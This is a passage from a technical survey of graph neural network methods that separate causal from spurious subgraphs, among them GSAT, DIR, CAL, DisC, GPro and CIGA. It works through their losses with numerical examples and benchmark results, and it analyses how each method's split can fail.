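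Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, object to size limits in general. The groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a ten-carbon ring system, and several may sit in different places. Their method, GSAT, computes a probability $p$ for each edge and keeps the edge with that probability on each training pass. A coin toss has no gradient, so they use the Gumbel-softmax trick, known as the Gumbel-sigmoid trick when there are only two outcomes. It draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the edge weight

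$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

All the randomness is in $u$, so $\alpha$ changes smoothly with $p$ and the gradient can pass through. A lower temperature $\tau$ pushes $\alpha$ towards 0 or 1. For example, with $p = 0.8$ and $u = 0.3$, $\alpha$ is 0.75 at $\tau = 0.5$ and above 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$. The probability that $\alpha$ exceeds one half is $p$.

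GSAT also charges each edge for departing from a default probability $r$:

$$p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

At the usual setting of $r = 0.7$, the penalty is zero for an edge with $p = 0.7$, 0.36 for an edge that is always kept, and 1.20 for an edge that is always removed. An edge that does not help with classification therefore drifts towards $p = 0.7$ and is dropped in 30% of the passes, which makes it an unreliable cue without removing it altogether. GSAT treats the edges whose probability approaches 1 as the causal subgraph and has no branch for the spurious part.

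Random sampling matters more to GSAT's accuracy than the information penalty does. Miao and colleagues tested both on Wu and colleagues' three-class graphs, in which the base matches the motif with a chosen probability in training and is random at test. At a probability of 0.5, GSAT reached 51.86% accuracy, compared with 40.34% with deterministic weights and 39.87% for an ordinary GIN. At 0.9, GSAT reached 44.22%, the deterministic version 37.98% and the GIN 38.57%. Keeping the sampling but removing the penalty raised accuracy at 0.9 to 49.84%, even though the mask then ranked the motif's edges less well (an AUC of 66.31% rather than 71.97%).

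Miao and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the case where $Y = f(G_c) + \epsilon$, with $f$ invertible and the noise $\epsilon$ independent of the graph. They conclude that the true $G_c$ maximises $I(G';Y) - \beta I(G';G)$ over all subgraphs $G'$, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. But one step of the proof requires the label to determine the causal subgraph, which is false when labels are noisy. If the motif matches the label in 85% of graphs and the base is irrelevant, the motif carries 0.39 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph. At $\beta = 0.5$ it scores −0.11, below the empty subgraph's score of zero. With noisy labels, too high a $\beta$ therefore favours discarding the causal part.

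### Shared encoders, separate encoders and stopped gradients

After the mask has divided the graph, one network can encode both parts, or each part can have its own.

| Method | Source of the mask | Encoder | Training signal for the spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR | Its own GNN | One GNN for both parts | Predict the label |
| CAL | A GNN shared by both branches | A separate GNN layer for each part | Predict all classes equally |
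| GSAT | The same GNN that classifies | One GNN, causal part only | None |
| GREA | Its own GNN | One GNN, before the mask | None of its own; used in mixing |

A shared encoder has fewer parameters and places both vectors in the same space, so adding the causal vector of one graph to the spurious vector of another is meaningful. GSAT's extensive sharing also lets a practitioner fine-tune an already trained GNN. Separate encoders can specialise because each can have its own loss without the two losses producing conflicting updates to the same weights. They require more computation, and the architecture alone does not ensure that one of them encodes the causal part.

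Training also has to limit which components each loss updates. One way is to stop a gradient, which means treating a component's output as a constant so that the loss cannot change that component. In DIR, the spurious branch learns to predict the label, but its loss updates only the final classifier, because updating the shared encoder too would train it to represent the shortcut. GREA instead trains the mask for a fixed number of epochs (passes through the data), then the encoder and classifier, and repeats.

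In CAL, the loss on the spurious branch is meant to influence the split. It penalises any departure from equal class probabilities, on the assumption that the spurious part should be useless for classification. This target fits only the covariate diagram. Under FIIF and PIIF, the loss rewards moving the informative pieces of the base into the causal branch.

### Mixing parts from different graphs

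DIR, CAL and GREA train on recombined graphs, which keep the label of the causal part. Recombining the parts imitates an intervention on the spurious part. If the split is right, the new spurious part carries no information about the label, so using it does not improve the network's predictions.

DIR stores spurious parts in a memory bank and draws replacements from it. The spurious branch's output, passed through a sigmoid, scales the causal branch's output to give a joint prediction. Training minimises

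$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\,\text{Var}_s[R_s]$$

where $R_s$ is the loss when every causal part has the spurious part $s$ as its partner. The variance term penalises a causal part whose predictions work with some partners and fail with others. At test time, DIR uses the causal branch alone. On the three-class graphs with a training bias of 0.9, Wu and colleagues measured 33.61% for ordinary training, which is chance level, 37.12% for DIR without the variance term and 39.87% for the full method. Even then, only about one in five of the edges that DIR ranked highest belonged to the motif.

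CAL adds a randomly chosen spurious vector to each causal vector. Sui and colleagues tested it on graphs from four classes. In the training set, 90% of the house motifs had a tree base, but the test set had no such association. A GCN reached 86.00% accuracy, and CAL built on a GCN reached 93.31%. When they added each graph's own spurious vector instead of a random one, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the plain GCN's.

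GREA pairs each causal vector with the spurious vectors of all other graphs in the batch (the graphs processed together). A batch of 256 graphs yields 65,280 combinations, each requiring only an addition and a pass through the classifier. The benefit varies widely. For predicting oxygen permeability on a dataset of 595 polymers, training without these combinations lowered the share of variance explained from 0.94 to 0.46. For predicting toxicity on the Tox21 dataset, it lowered the AUC only from 0.782 to 0.781. The polymer experiment used a random split, so its large gain shows better learning from few examples rather than resistance to a distribution shift.

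### DisC step by step

DisC, the method of Fan and colleagues, uses two full encoders and assumes that the spurious part is easier to learn. Its mask generator is a small network that takes the original features $x_i$ and $x_j$ of an edge's two end nodes:

$$c_{ij} = \sigma(\text{MLP}([x_i, x_j])), \qquad b_{ij} = 1 - c_{ij}$$

The weights $c_{ij}$ define the causal subgraph and $b_{ij}$ the spurious one. Fan and colleagues describe this as a global view because the same network weights every edge in every graph. The weight of an edge depends only on the features of its two end nodes. In the coloured digits, node colour and position help to distinguish strokes from background. In a motif-and-base graph whose nodes all had the same features, every edge would get the same weight, so the mask could not separate a house motif from a tree base.

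Both subgraphs also keep the features of all nodes. The causal encoder therefore still receives the background colours, and the losses have to stop it from using them.

The causal encoder turns the causal subgraph into $z_c$, and the spurious encoder turns the spurious subgraph into $z_s$. Two linear classifiers, $C_c$ and $C_s$, both take the concatenated vector $z = [z_c; z_s]$ as input. Fan and colleagues stop the gradients so that the loss from $C_s$ does not update the causal encoder and the loss from $C_c$ does not update the spurious encoder. Both losses can still update the mask generator because it comes before the encoders.

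**The spurious encoder.** Fan and colleagues train this branch with generalised cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that $C_s$ gives to the correct label, the loss is

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the cross-entropy, $\text{CE} = -\ln p$. The gradient of the loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, the value used in the experiments, the gradient is scaled by 0.96 for a graph with confidence $p = 0.95$ and by 0.32 for one with $p = 0.2$. The loss therefore gives relatively more weight to graphs that the branch already classifies well. If colour is the easy cue, these are the graphs whose colour matches the digit.

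The change is more modest than Fan and colleagues' word "amplify" might suggest. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's raw score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.05 for the easy graph and 0.8 for the hard one. The hard graph's gradient is therefore 16 times as large, and after scaling it is still about five times as large. Generalised cross-entropy reduces the influence of the exceptions, which makes it easier for the branch to learn a shortcut without fitting them.

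**The causal encoder.** The causal branch concentrates on graphs that the spurious branch gets wrong. Each graph's cross-entropy is multiplied by the weight

$$W(z) = \frac{\text{CE}(C_s(z), y)}{\text{CE}(C_c(z), y) + \text{CE}(C_s(z), y)}$$

Consider a red-background graph of a digit other than 0, on which the spurious classifier has a loss of 2.3 and the causal classifier a loss of 0.7. Its weight is 2.3/3.0 = 0.77. For a graph whose colour matches the digit, the losses might be 0.05 and 0.7, which gives a weight of 0.07. If the 5% of training graphs with a randomly chosen colour at a bias of 0.95 all had a weight of 0.77 and the rest 0.07, they would make up more than a third of the total weight. The first stage of training minimises

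$$L_D = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_c(z), y) + \text{GCE}(C_s(z), y)$$

**Swapping $z_s$ between graphs.** Reweighting does not remove the correlation between $z_c$ and $z_s$, because both still come from the same biased graphs. Halfway through training, after 100 of 200 epochs, DisC starts to shuffle the spurious vectors within each batch. A graph keeps its own $z_c$ and receives another graph's vector $\hat z_s$. The causal classifier must predict the label $y$ that belongs to $z_c$, and the spurious classifier must predict the label $\hat y$ of the graph that supplied $\hat z_s$:

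$$L_G = W(z)\,\text{CE}(C_c([z_c; \hat z_s]), y) + \text{GCE}(C_s([z_c; \hat z_s]), \hat y)$$

The total loss is $L_D + \lambda_G L_G$, with $\lambda_G = 10$. At a bias of 0.95, the colour represented in $z_s$ matches the digit in about 95% of the original graphs but only about 10% of the shuffled ones, so $C_c$ gains little from using it. Moving the label along with $\hat z_s$ preserves the shortcut for the spurious branch. The delay matters because shuffling helps only if the vectors are already fairly well separated. Any colour information that has leaked into $z_c$ stays there after the swap and still predicts the label.

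The table gives accuracy on digits whose colours are unrelated to their labels. LDD is a general debiasing method that also reweights and swaps vectors but has no edge mask. Fan and colleagues combined it with a GCN.

| Method (all with a GCN) | Bias 0.8 | Bias 0.9 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDD, training colours | 64.95 | 56.65 | 46.83 |
| DisC, training colours | 82.60 | 78.14 | 63.47 |
| DisC, new colours | 82.73 | 77.70 | 65.48 |

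DisC improves greatly on the plain GCN, which scored 13.50% at the highest bias, and new colours hardly affect DisC's performance. The test with new colours has a small flaw, since one of the ten, cyan, was the training colour for the digit 5. Fan and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate using a validation set with a bias of only 0.5, and practitioners may not have such relatively unbiased data.

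Gains were smaller where the bias did less harm to the ordinary network's accuracy. On graphs of clothing images with coloured backgrounds, DisC raised the GCN's accuracy from 63.60% to 66.85% at a bias of 0.8 and from 47.69% to 63.93% at 0.95. With GCNII at a bias of 0.8, it made almost no difference (66.47% against 66.68%).

The ablation suggests that the edge mask and the swap support each other. Without swapping in either method, DisC still did better than LDD in most cases, which suggests that the mask helps. Adding swapping improved DisC further but seldom helped LDD and sometimes harmed it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to LDD's poorly separated vectors, which act as noise when recombined. Setting $q$ to 0.1, which nearly restores ordinary cross-entropy, reduced accuracy. They also used a trained DisC mask to weight and prune the graphs' edges, then trained an ordinary GIN and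 GCNII on the result. Both did better than on the original graphs, so the mask is useful to other networks too.

### GPro: removing edges in steps

DisC scores every edge in one pass from raw features. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference*, argue that a single step cannot separate the causal and spurious parts of a complicated graph. Their method, GPro, removes the edges that look least causal, encodes the remaining graph, and scores its edges again.

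GPro has two towers, one for each part, with the same design but separate weights. At each step, a GNN updates the node vectors. A small network combines each node's vector with its number of neighbours to give $q_i$, and a second network scores each edge:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \sigma(\text{MLP}([\text{sim}(q_i, q_j); q_i; q_j]))$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Unlike in DisC, the score of an edge therefore reflects its surroundings. The tower then ranks the edges, removes the lowest-scoring share and passes the smaller graph to the next step. A consistency loss keeps the edge scores of the two towers close to each other.

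The share of edges that GPro removes is not entirely clear. Xu and colleagues define the parameter $\rho$ as the share removed at each step, with 10% as an example, but set it to 0.9 for the causal tower and 0.8 for the spurious one. If these values are the shares kept, two steps leave 81% of the edges in the causal tower and 64% in the spurious one. The two subgraphs would then have at least 45% of the graph's edges in common, so much of the separation would have to come from the losses.

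These losses largely follow DisC, with ordinary cross-entropy for the causal branch, generalised cross-entropy for the spurious branch, and a contrastive term. GPro applies the weight $W$ only to its counterfactual examples, artificial combinations that it makes in two ways. One is DisC's shuffle of spurious vectors. The other keeps a graph's own spurious vector but gives it the mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $s'$ of another graph's:

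$$\tilde z_s = s'\,\frac{z_s - \mu}{s} + \mu'$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the vector's own mean and standard deviation. The spurious classifier must predict the other graph's label in both cases, which is odd in the second case because that graph contributes only two numbers.

On the coloured digits, GPro scored 88.87%, 87.58% and 79.34% at the three bias levels, and 88.78%, 87.82% and 79.54% with new colours. Its lead over CAL built on a GAT, the best earlier method in the comparison, grew from 0.66 points at a bias of 0.8 to about 10 points at 0.95. Xu and colleagues list the same scores for DisC that Fan and colleagues had published.

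The stepwise removal accounts for only part of the improvement. At a bias of 0.95, GPro's average lead across the digits, clothing and a third dataset of Japanese characters was 6.86 points with the default two steps and 4.02 with one. At a bias of 0.9, removing all counterfactual examples reduced performance by 4.59 points on digits, 6.75 on clothing and 10.10 on characters. Removing only one of the two kinds reduced it by less than 2 points on each dataset, so either kind alone provides most of the benefit. Mixing parts appears to matter at least as much as the more elaborate mask.

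### How the split fails

A mask can keep the whole graph, and the pooled data in the motif-and-base example favour this outcome because the whole graph carries 0.64 bits about the label and the motif only 0.39. A part of a graph cannot carry more information about the label than the whole, yet Sui and colleagues argue that CAL's mask will not converge to the full graph because the causal part does. CAL's other losses also do little to prevent this outcome. An almost empty spurious branch can easily predict all classes equally, and adding its nearly constant vector to other graphs changes nothing. CAL still did well in its own tests, but there the motif determined the label without noise, so keeping the base brought no advantage.

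This failure shows up as an average causal weight close to 1 together with test accuracy close to that of an ordinary GNN. Budgets such as DIR's fixed share or GREA's target prevent it, but they cannot ensure that the mask keeps the right pieces.

The spurious vector $z_s$ can also end up carrying no useful information even when the mask looks reasonable. CAL allows this because it trains the spurious branch to assign equal probability to every class, which an encoder can do by ignoring its input. DisC and GPro discourage it by training the spurious branch to predict labels. Shuffling $z_s$ does not detect the problem, because a good causal classifier's predictions should stay the same whether or not $z_s$ is informative. A better check is to freeze the spurious encoder and train a small classifier to recover a known spurious feature, such as the background colour, from $z_s$. If the classifier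 does no better than chance, $z_s$ is uninformative and the mixed examples have added no real variation.

Swapped roles are harder to notice, because each branch has learned something coherent. Where the true causal edges are known, a mask that ranks them worse than chance is a warning sign. Miao and colleagues measured how well DIR's mask ranked the digit's edges above the rest in uncoloured digit graphs and found an AUC of only 32.35%, which means the mask tended to rank background edges higher. This might be a swap, but DIR still classified 88.51% of the graphs correctly, perhaps because the outline of the background also reveals the digit. Wu and colleagues observed that DIR's mask changes mostly early in training and little afterwards, which suggests that such errors can persist.

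DisC and GPro are especially prone to swapping the two parts because they treat whatever is easy to learn as spurious. Suppose that the motif and base are equally easy to detect, that the spurious branch learns whichever predicts the label better, and that graphs it classifies correctly get a weight of 0.07 while those it misclassifies get 0.77. In the pooled data from environments A and B, the base is the better predictor. After reweighting, the base matches the label in less than 40% of the data and the motif still matches in 85%, so the causal branch correctly learns the motif. In data from B alone, the motif is the better predictor, at 85% against 80%. Reweighting then reduces the motif's match to about a third and leaves the base at 80%, so the causal branch learns the base. Swapping vectors between graphs reinforces this mistake.

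If environment labels are available, a practitioner can detect this reversal by measuring the causal branch's accuracy separately in A and B, because only a branch that uses the motif is equally accurate in both.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that DisC has no category for parts of a graph that are neither causal nor correlated with the label. The mask must still divide the weight of these parts between the two branches, and the training losses only weakly constrain the split. A stray ring or side chain in the causal subgraph is therefore not always evidence that the classifier relies on it.

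## Contrastive objectives that compare graphs with the same label

A mask needs a training signal that distinguishes causal edges from spurious ones, and prediction losses alone often do not provide it. Contrastive objectives get a signal by comparing graphs, pulling the vectors of chosen pairs together and pushing other vectors apart. Two molecules with the same label and functional group but different scaffolds will have similar vectors if those vectors represent the functional group, but not if they represent the scaffold. CIGA trains its mask on this principle without environment labels. GPro also includes a contrastive term, as Xu and colleagues describe, but it relies on several other losses as well.

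### The supervised contrastive loss

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, developed the standard form of the loss for classifying images. An encoder turns every example in a batch into a vector $z$ of length one. Each example in turn serves as the anchor $i$. Its positives $P(i)$ are the other examples with the same label, its negatives are the examples with different labels, and $A(i)$ contains both. The loss for one anchor is

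$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Khosla and colleagues sum the loss over all anchors, while *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) restates it as an average over the batch.

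Consider an anchor with one positive at similarity 0.8 and two negatives at 0.6 and −0.2, with $\tau = 0.5$. The three exponentials are $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, $e^{1.2} = 3.32$ and $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$, so

$$L_i = -\ln\frac{4.95}{4.95 + 3.32 + 0.67} = -\ln 0.554 = 0.59$$

The same fractions determine the gradient. The positive pulls the anchor with a weight of 1 − 0.554 = 0.446, and the two negatives push it away with weights of 0.371 and 0.075, so the closer negative has about five times as much influence as the distant one. At $\tau = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.13, and the closer negative has about 3,000 times as much influence as the distant one. Khosla and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$ and found that extremely low temperatures made training numerically unstable.

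Khosla and colleagues found that averaging over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 78.7% to 67.4%. The better version beat ordinary cross-entropy, which reached 78.2% with the same network, by only half a point. These experiments did not include a planted spurious cue.

### How CIGA does without environment labels

CIGA has two parts. A featuriser $g$ selects a subgraph $\hat G_c$ as its estimate of the causal subgraph, and a classifier $f_c$ predicts the label from $\hat G_c$. The featuriser weights edges with the same formula as DIR and keeps a share $s_c$ of them. Chen and colleagues start from the goal

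$$\max_{f_c,\,g}\; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \perp E, \quad \hat G_c = g(G)$$

where $\perp$ means "independent of". Without environment labels nobody can enforce this condition directly, but dropping it does not work either. Under FIIF, a piece of the base can replace an equally informative piece of the motif. Under PIIF the base has extra information about the label, so adding it improves the objective.

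Chen and colleagues therefore look for a property of $G_c$ that can replace the condition. Two graphs with the same hidden cause $C$ should have similar causal subgraphs even if they come from different environments, whereas their spurious parts vary. Two graphs from the same environment with different causes should have dissimilar causal subgraphs, and adding spurious pieces would make the selected subgraphs more alike. The true $G_c$ should therefore maximize the similarity between subgraphs with the same cause minus the similarity between subgraphs with different causes.

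Since $C$ is hidden, they use the label as a proxy for it, because the relation between $C$ and $Y$ is the same in every environment. They also drop the subtracted term. If all classes had similar subgraphs, $\hat G_c$ could not predict the label, so maximising $I(\hat G_c; Y)$ already prevents this. The result is the first version, CIGAv1:

$$\max_{f_c,\,g}\; I(\hat G_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max_{|\hat G_c| \le s_c} I(\hat G_c; \tilde G_c \mid Y)$$

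Here $\tilde G_c$ is the subgraph that $g$ selects from another training graph with the same label. Without the size limit, the whole graph is a solution.

Because the right size is usually unknown, CIGAv2 replaces the limit with a term for the remaining subgraph $\hat G_s = G - \hat G_c$:

$$\max_{f_c,\,g}\; I(\hat G_c; Y) + I(\hat G_s; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat G_c \in \arg\max I(\hat G_c; \tilde G_c \mid Y), \quad I(\hat G_s; Y) \le I(\hat G_c; Y)$$

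If $\hat G_c$ includes part of the base, the remainder $\hat G_s$ loses some information about the label. Rewarding $I(\hat G_s; Y)$ is meant to keep that part in the remainder, and the inequality is meant to stop the causal subgraph from ending up there too.

In training, the contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ replaces the mutual information between same-label subgraphs, with graphs of other labels as negatives. A term modelled on the hinge loss, which switches off once a condition is met, handles the remainder. If $R_c^i$ and $R_s^i$ are the classification losses on graph $i$ from $\hat G_c$ and $\hat G_s$, CIGAv2 minimises

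$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_c^i + \alpha L_{\text{con}} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i R_s^i \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_c^i \le R_s^i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the causal part of a graph has a loss of 0.4 and the remainder 0.9. The last term is then active, and training improves the remainder's prediction. If the remainder's loss falls to 0.3, the term switches off. (One equation in the paper's appendix has the inequality reversed, which would reward the remainder only after it had overtaken the causal part.) CIGAv1 omits the last term.

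By default, the contrastive loss uses vectors from the featuriser's GNN, which has already passed messages across the whole graph. Information about the base can therefore leak into the causal vector, as in GREA, even if the mask selects only the motif.

### The theorem and its gaps

Chen and colleagues' theorem states that every solution of either version gives an invariant GNN, meaning one that minimises the loss in the worst environment. It requires the following:

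- The graphs come from the FIIF or PIIF process, and the cause satisfies the entropy assumption $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$.
- The function that produces $G_c$ from $C$ is invertible, and so is the function that joins $G_c$ and $G_s$. The graph therefore preserves all information about the cause.
- Every training environment contributes the same number of graphs.
- For CIGAv1 only, all causal subgraphs have the same size, $s_c$.

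In the proof for CIGAv1, $\hat G_c$ has a fixed size, so including a piece of the base means leaving out a piece of the motif. The base pieces in two graphs with the same label are independent given the label and environments, so they add nothing to the mutual information. The proof concludes that leaving out the motif piece must lower the mutual information.

That last step requires the motifs of two same-label graphs to be informative about each other even when the label is known. Independently drawn graphs don't meet this requirement. In the motif-and-base example, 85% of the graphs with the first label contain a house, whether or not the partner graph contains one. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero for every possible subgraph, and the constraint excludes none of them. The contrastive loss avoids this problem because its negatives have other labels, so it favors features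 that are more alike within a label than between labels. But this is a different quantity from the one in the theorem, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

CIGAv2 also has difficulty with redundant bases. In environment B, where the entropy assumption holds, the motif carries 0.39 bits about the label, the base 0.28 and both together 0.54. Suppose that half of a tree or ladder is enough to recognise it. With the correct split, the two information terms sum to 0.67 bits. If half of the base moves into $\hat G_c$, that subgraph has 0.54 bits and the remainder still has 0.28, for a total of 0.82. The contaminated subgraph therefore scores higher. The proof misses this case by counting the moved piece as a loss to the remainder even when the rest of the base contains the same information. This is an example of the contamination under PIIF to which Halder and colleagues object.

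### Results on synthetic motif graphs

Chen and colleagues tested CIGA on graphs from three classes, each with its own motif, which was a house, a cycle or a crane. Each graph also had a base, which was a tree, a ladder or a wheel. In training, each motif appeared with its associated base with probability $b$, the bias, and with each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. The motif fully determined the label, so the diagram was FIIF. The dataset had 9,000 training, 3,000 validation and 3,000 test graphs, and only the training graphs had the bias. Graph sizes also differed between training and test, and node features were random.

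The comparison included CNC, introduced by Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) in *Correct-N-Contrast*, which applies a contrastive loss to the whole input without splitting it. ASAP selects part of the graph but uses no contrastive loss. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Graph split | Contrastive loss | Bias 0.33 | Bias 0.60 | Bias 0.90 |
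|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | No | 59.49 (3.50) | 55.48 (4.84) | 49.64 (4.63) |
| CNC | No | Yes | 70.44 (2.55) | 66.79 (9.42) | 50.25 (10.7) |
| ASAP | Yes | No | 64.87 (13.8) | 64.85 (10.6) | 57.29 (14.5) |
| CIGAv1 | Yes | Yes | 71.07 (3.60) | 63.23 (9.61) | 51.78 (7.29) |
| CIGAv2 | Yes | Yes | 77.33 (9.13) | 69.29 (3.06) | 63.41 (7.38) |

At a bias of 0.90, CIGAv2 scored nearly 14 points more than ordinary training and 13 more than CNC. CIGAv1, which also splits the graph and uses a contrastive loss, beat CNC by only 1.5 points at that bias and lost to it at 0.60. Most of CIGAv2's advantage at 0.90 therefore appears only with the additional term for the remainder. Chen and colleagues regard the gap between CIGAv2 and CNC as strong evidence that splitting the graph is necessary. The results support a weaker conclusion. A split may well be necessary for the gain,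 because the additional term requires one, but combining a split with same-label pairs was not enough.

CNC also chooses its pairs differently, using an ordinary model's mistakes on the training set. On these graphs, most methods reached more than 99% training accuracy, and a model that makes almost no mistakes gives CNC few useful pairs. CNC's low score may be partly due to this lack of pairs rather than the missing split.

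With five runs per method, the gap between CIGAv2 and CNC at a bias of 0.90 is a little over two standard errors, with a standard error of about 5.8 points. CIGAv2's lead over ordinary training is about three and a half standard errors. Its 6-point lead over ASAP is smaller than the standard error of about 7 points, so these runs do not establish that CIGAv2 is better than a splitting method without contrastive learning.

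Two features of the experiment limit how well the scores test the theorem. Both versions of CIGA kept a quarter of the edges, so the experiment did not test CIGAv2 without a fixed size. Like DIR's share, this one includes base edges even if the ranking is perfect, about ten in a house graph of average size (66 edges). Chen and colleagues also used the unbiased validation graphs to choose the settings, including $\alpha$ from seven values and $\beta$ from four. A practitioner whose validation data share the training bias could not choose settings this way.

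In a harder version, the node features also matched the label with probability $b$. At $b = 0.90$, CIGAv2 scored 54.25% (5.38), CIGAv1 49.01% (9.92), CNC 41.58% (1.90) and ordinary training 41.36% (3.29). CNC's contrastive loss on whole graphs brought no gain over ordinary training, and CIGAv1 led CNC by about 1.6 standard errors. When Chen and colleagues removed the bias by shuffling the training and test data together, ordinary training reached 88.73%, about 34 points above CIGAv2's score on the biased data.

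### When same-label graphs agree more often on the base

In those experiments the motif always matched the label. In the pooled motif-and-base data it matches in 85% of graphs and the base in 87.5%. Two graphs with the same label have the same motif if it matches the label in both or in neither, and the same holds for the base:

$$\text{motif: } 0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\% \qquad \text{base: } 0.875^2 + 0.125^2 = 78.1\%$$

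Graphs with different labels have the same motif in 25.5% of cases and the same base in 21.9%. Keeping the base therefore makes positives more alike and negatives less alike than keeping the motif does. Suppose the featuriser keeps only one part and the encoder gives its two possible forms opposite vectors. With one positive, one negative and a temperature of 1, the average loss is 0.53 for the motif and 0.47 for the base. Minimising the contrastive loss therefore makes the featuriser keep the base, and the classification loss does not correct this mistake because the base also predicts the pooled labels better.

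CIGA's measured accuracy follows the same pattern. The table uses the three-class graphs from the GALA paper by Chen and colleagues, with a motif strength of 0.8. If mismatches are spread evenly over the other two classes, 66% of same-label pairs have the same motif.

| Base strength | Same-label pairs that agree on the base | CIGA accuracy | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44.0% | 84.03% | 77.33% |
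| 0.7 | 53.5% | 83.21% | 75.65% |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 57.87% | 51.37% |

CIGA's performance stays about the same as pairs of graphs with the same label share a motif more often. It drops by 25 points when they share a base more often, but remains better than that of ordinary training.

In the two-class coloured digits, too, same-label pairs agree less often on the digit (62.5% of cases) than on the colour (74.5%). On the test set, where the colour usually indicates the wrong class, Chen and colleagues measured accuracies of 13.96% for ordinary training, 19.77% for CIGAv1 and 44.91% for CIGAv2. Even CIGAv2 was slightly less accurate than random guessing. CIGAv1's standard deviation of 17.1 points is nearly as large as its mean, which suggests that some runs learned not to rely on the colour and others did not.

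### Choosing different pairs

Whether this failure occurs depends on which graphs are paired. In environment B alone, same-label pairs agree on the base in only 68% of cases, so the loss favours the motif. Using environment labels to pair graphs from A with graphs from B does not prevent the failure here, because such pairs agree on the base in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77% of cases, still more often than on the motif.

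CNC selects harder pairs. An ordinary model first makes a prediction for every training example. An anchor's positives have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction, and its negatives have a different label but the same prediction. If the ordinary model predicts from the base alone in the pooled data, positives never have the anchor's base but have its motif in 74.5% of cases, while negatives always have its base. The motif therefore helps satisfy the loss, and the base does not.

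Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which 95% of the birds appear against the expected background of land or water. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 62.3% with pairs chosen by class alone, about the same as with ordinary training (62.6%), and 88.5% with CNC's pairs. Combining CNC's positives with negatives from any other class gave 82.2%, so the positives account for most of the gain. Average accuracy fell from 96.8% with class-only pairs to 90.9% with CNC's pairs, because the background no longer helped on typical photographs.

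Like DisC, CNC goes wrong in environment B, where the motif is the stronger predictor. If the ordinary model relies on the motif, CNC's positive pairs never share a motif but share a base in 68% of cases, so the contrastive loss favours the base.

### Collapsed vectors and small batches

An encoder can give every graph the same vector, a failure called collapse. All similarities are then equal, and with one positive and $M$ negatives the loss is $\ln(M+1)$. A batch of 32 graphs from three equally common classes leaves about 21 negatives per anchor, so a collapsed encoder has a loss of $\ln 22 = 3.09$. Collapse typically shows up as a loss that stays near this value while classification accuracy stays near chance.

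Three class vectors can at best have a pairwise cosine similarity of −0.5. At a temperature of 1, which Chen and colleagues used, the contrastive loss with 21 negatives therefore cannot fall below 1.74, even when the classes are perfectly separated. A loss curve that levels off near 1.7 indicates that the model has separated the classes, though it may have done so by their bases.

If the spurious attribute is known for some graphs, the spread within each class provides a further check. Zhang and colleagues define an alignment loss as the average distance between vectors of examples with the same label but different spurious attributes. They prove that the gap between a class's worst-group loss and its average loss is at most a constant times the alignment loss, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. On Waterbirds, the alignment loss was 6.93 with pairs chosen by class alone and 6.02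 with CNC's pairs, on the paper's scale. The estimated mutual information between the vectors and the background differed much more, at 4.84 with class-only pairs and 0.02 with CNC's. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector would have an alignment loss of zero, so a low value is reassuring only if the classifier is also accurate.

Small batches may also contain no pair of graphs that shows that the base is spurious. In the three-class graphs at a bias of 0.90, about one training graph in 30 is a house graph with an unusual base. The probability that a batch of 32 contains none is $(29/30)^{32}$, or 34%. So in about a third of batches, every house graph has a tree base, and the loss cannot distinguish the house from the base. With batches of 128, the probability falls to about 1%. CIGA used batches of 32 on these graphs, which may have contributed to the large differences between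 its runs.

Rare labels make this worse. If 3% of molecules are active, three-quarters of batches of 32 contain at most one active molecule. An active anchor in such a batch has no positive, so the implementation has to skip it. Averaging the contrastive loss separately for each class reveals the gap, which the overall average hides. A practitioner can sample each class in fixed numbers or store vectors from earlier batches. Khosla and colleagues reached 79.1% on ImageNet with batches of 256 and a memory of 8,192 stored vectors, slightly more than with batches of 6,144 and no memory. Stored vectors add comparisons, but they correct the preference for the base only if the base differs within enough of the additional pairs.

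## Penalties that make the two representations independent of each other

A contrastive loss compares the causal vectors $z_c$ of different graphs, but it does not compare $z_c$ with the spurious vector $z_s$ of the same graph, so information about the base can end up in both. A common remedy is to measure how strongly the two vectors depend on each other across a batch and add the result to the loss. These measures differ in how much computation they need and in the kinds of dependence they detect. A more basic problem with all of them is that the true causal and spurious parts are often dependent themselves.

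### The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion

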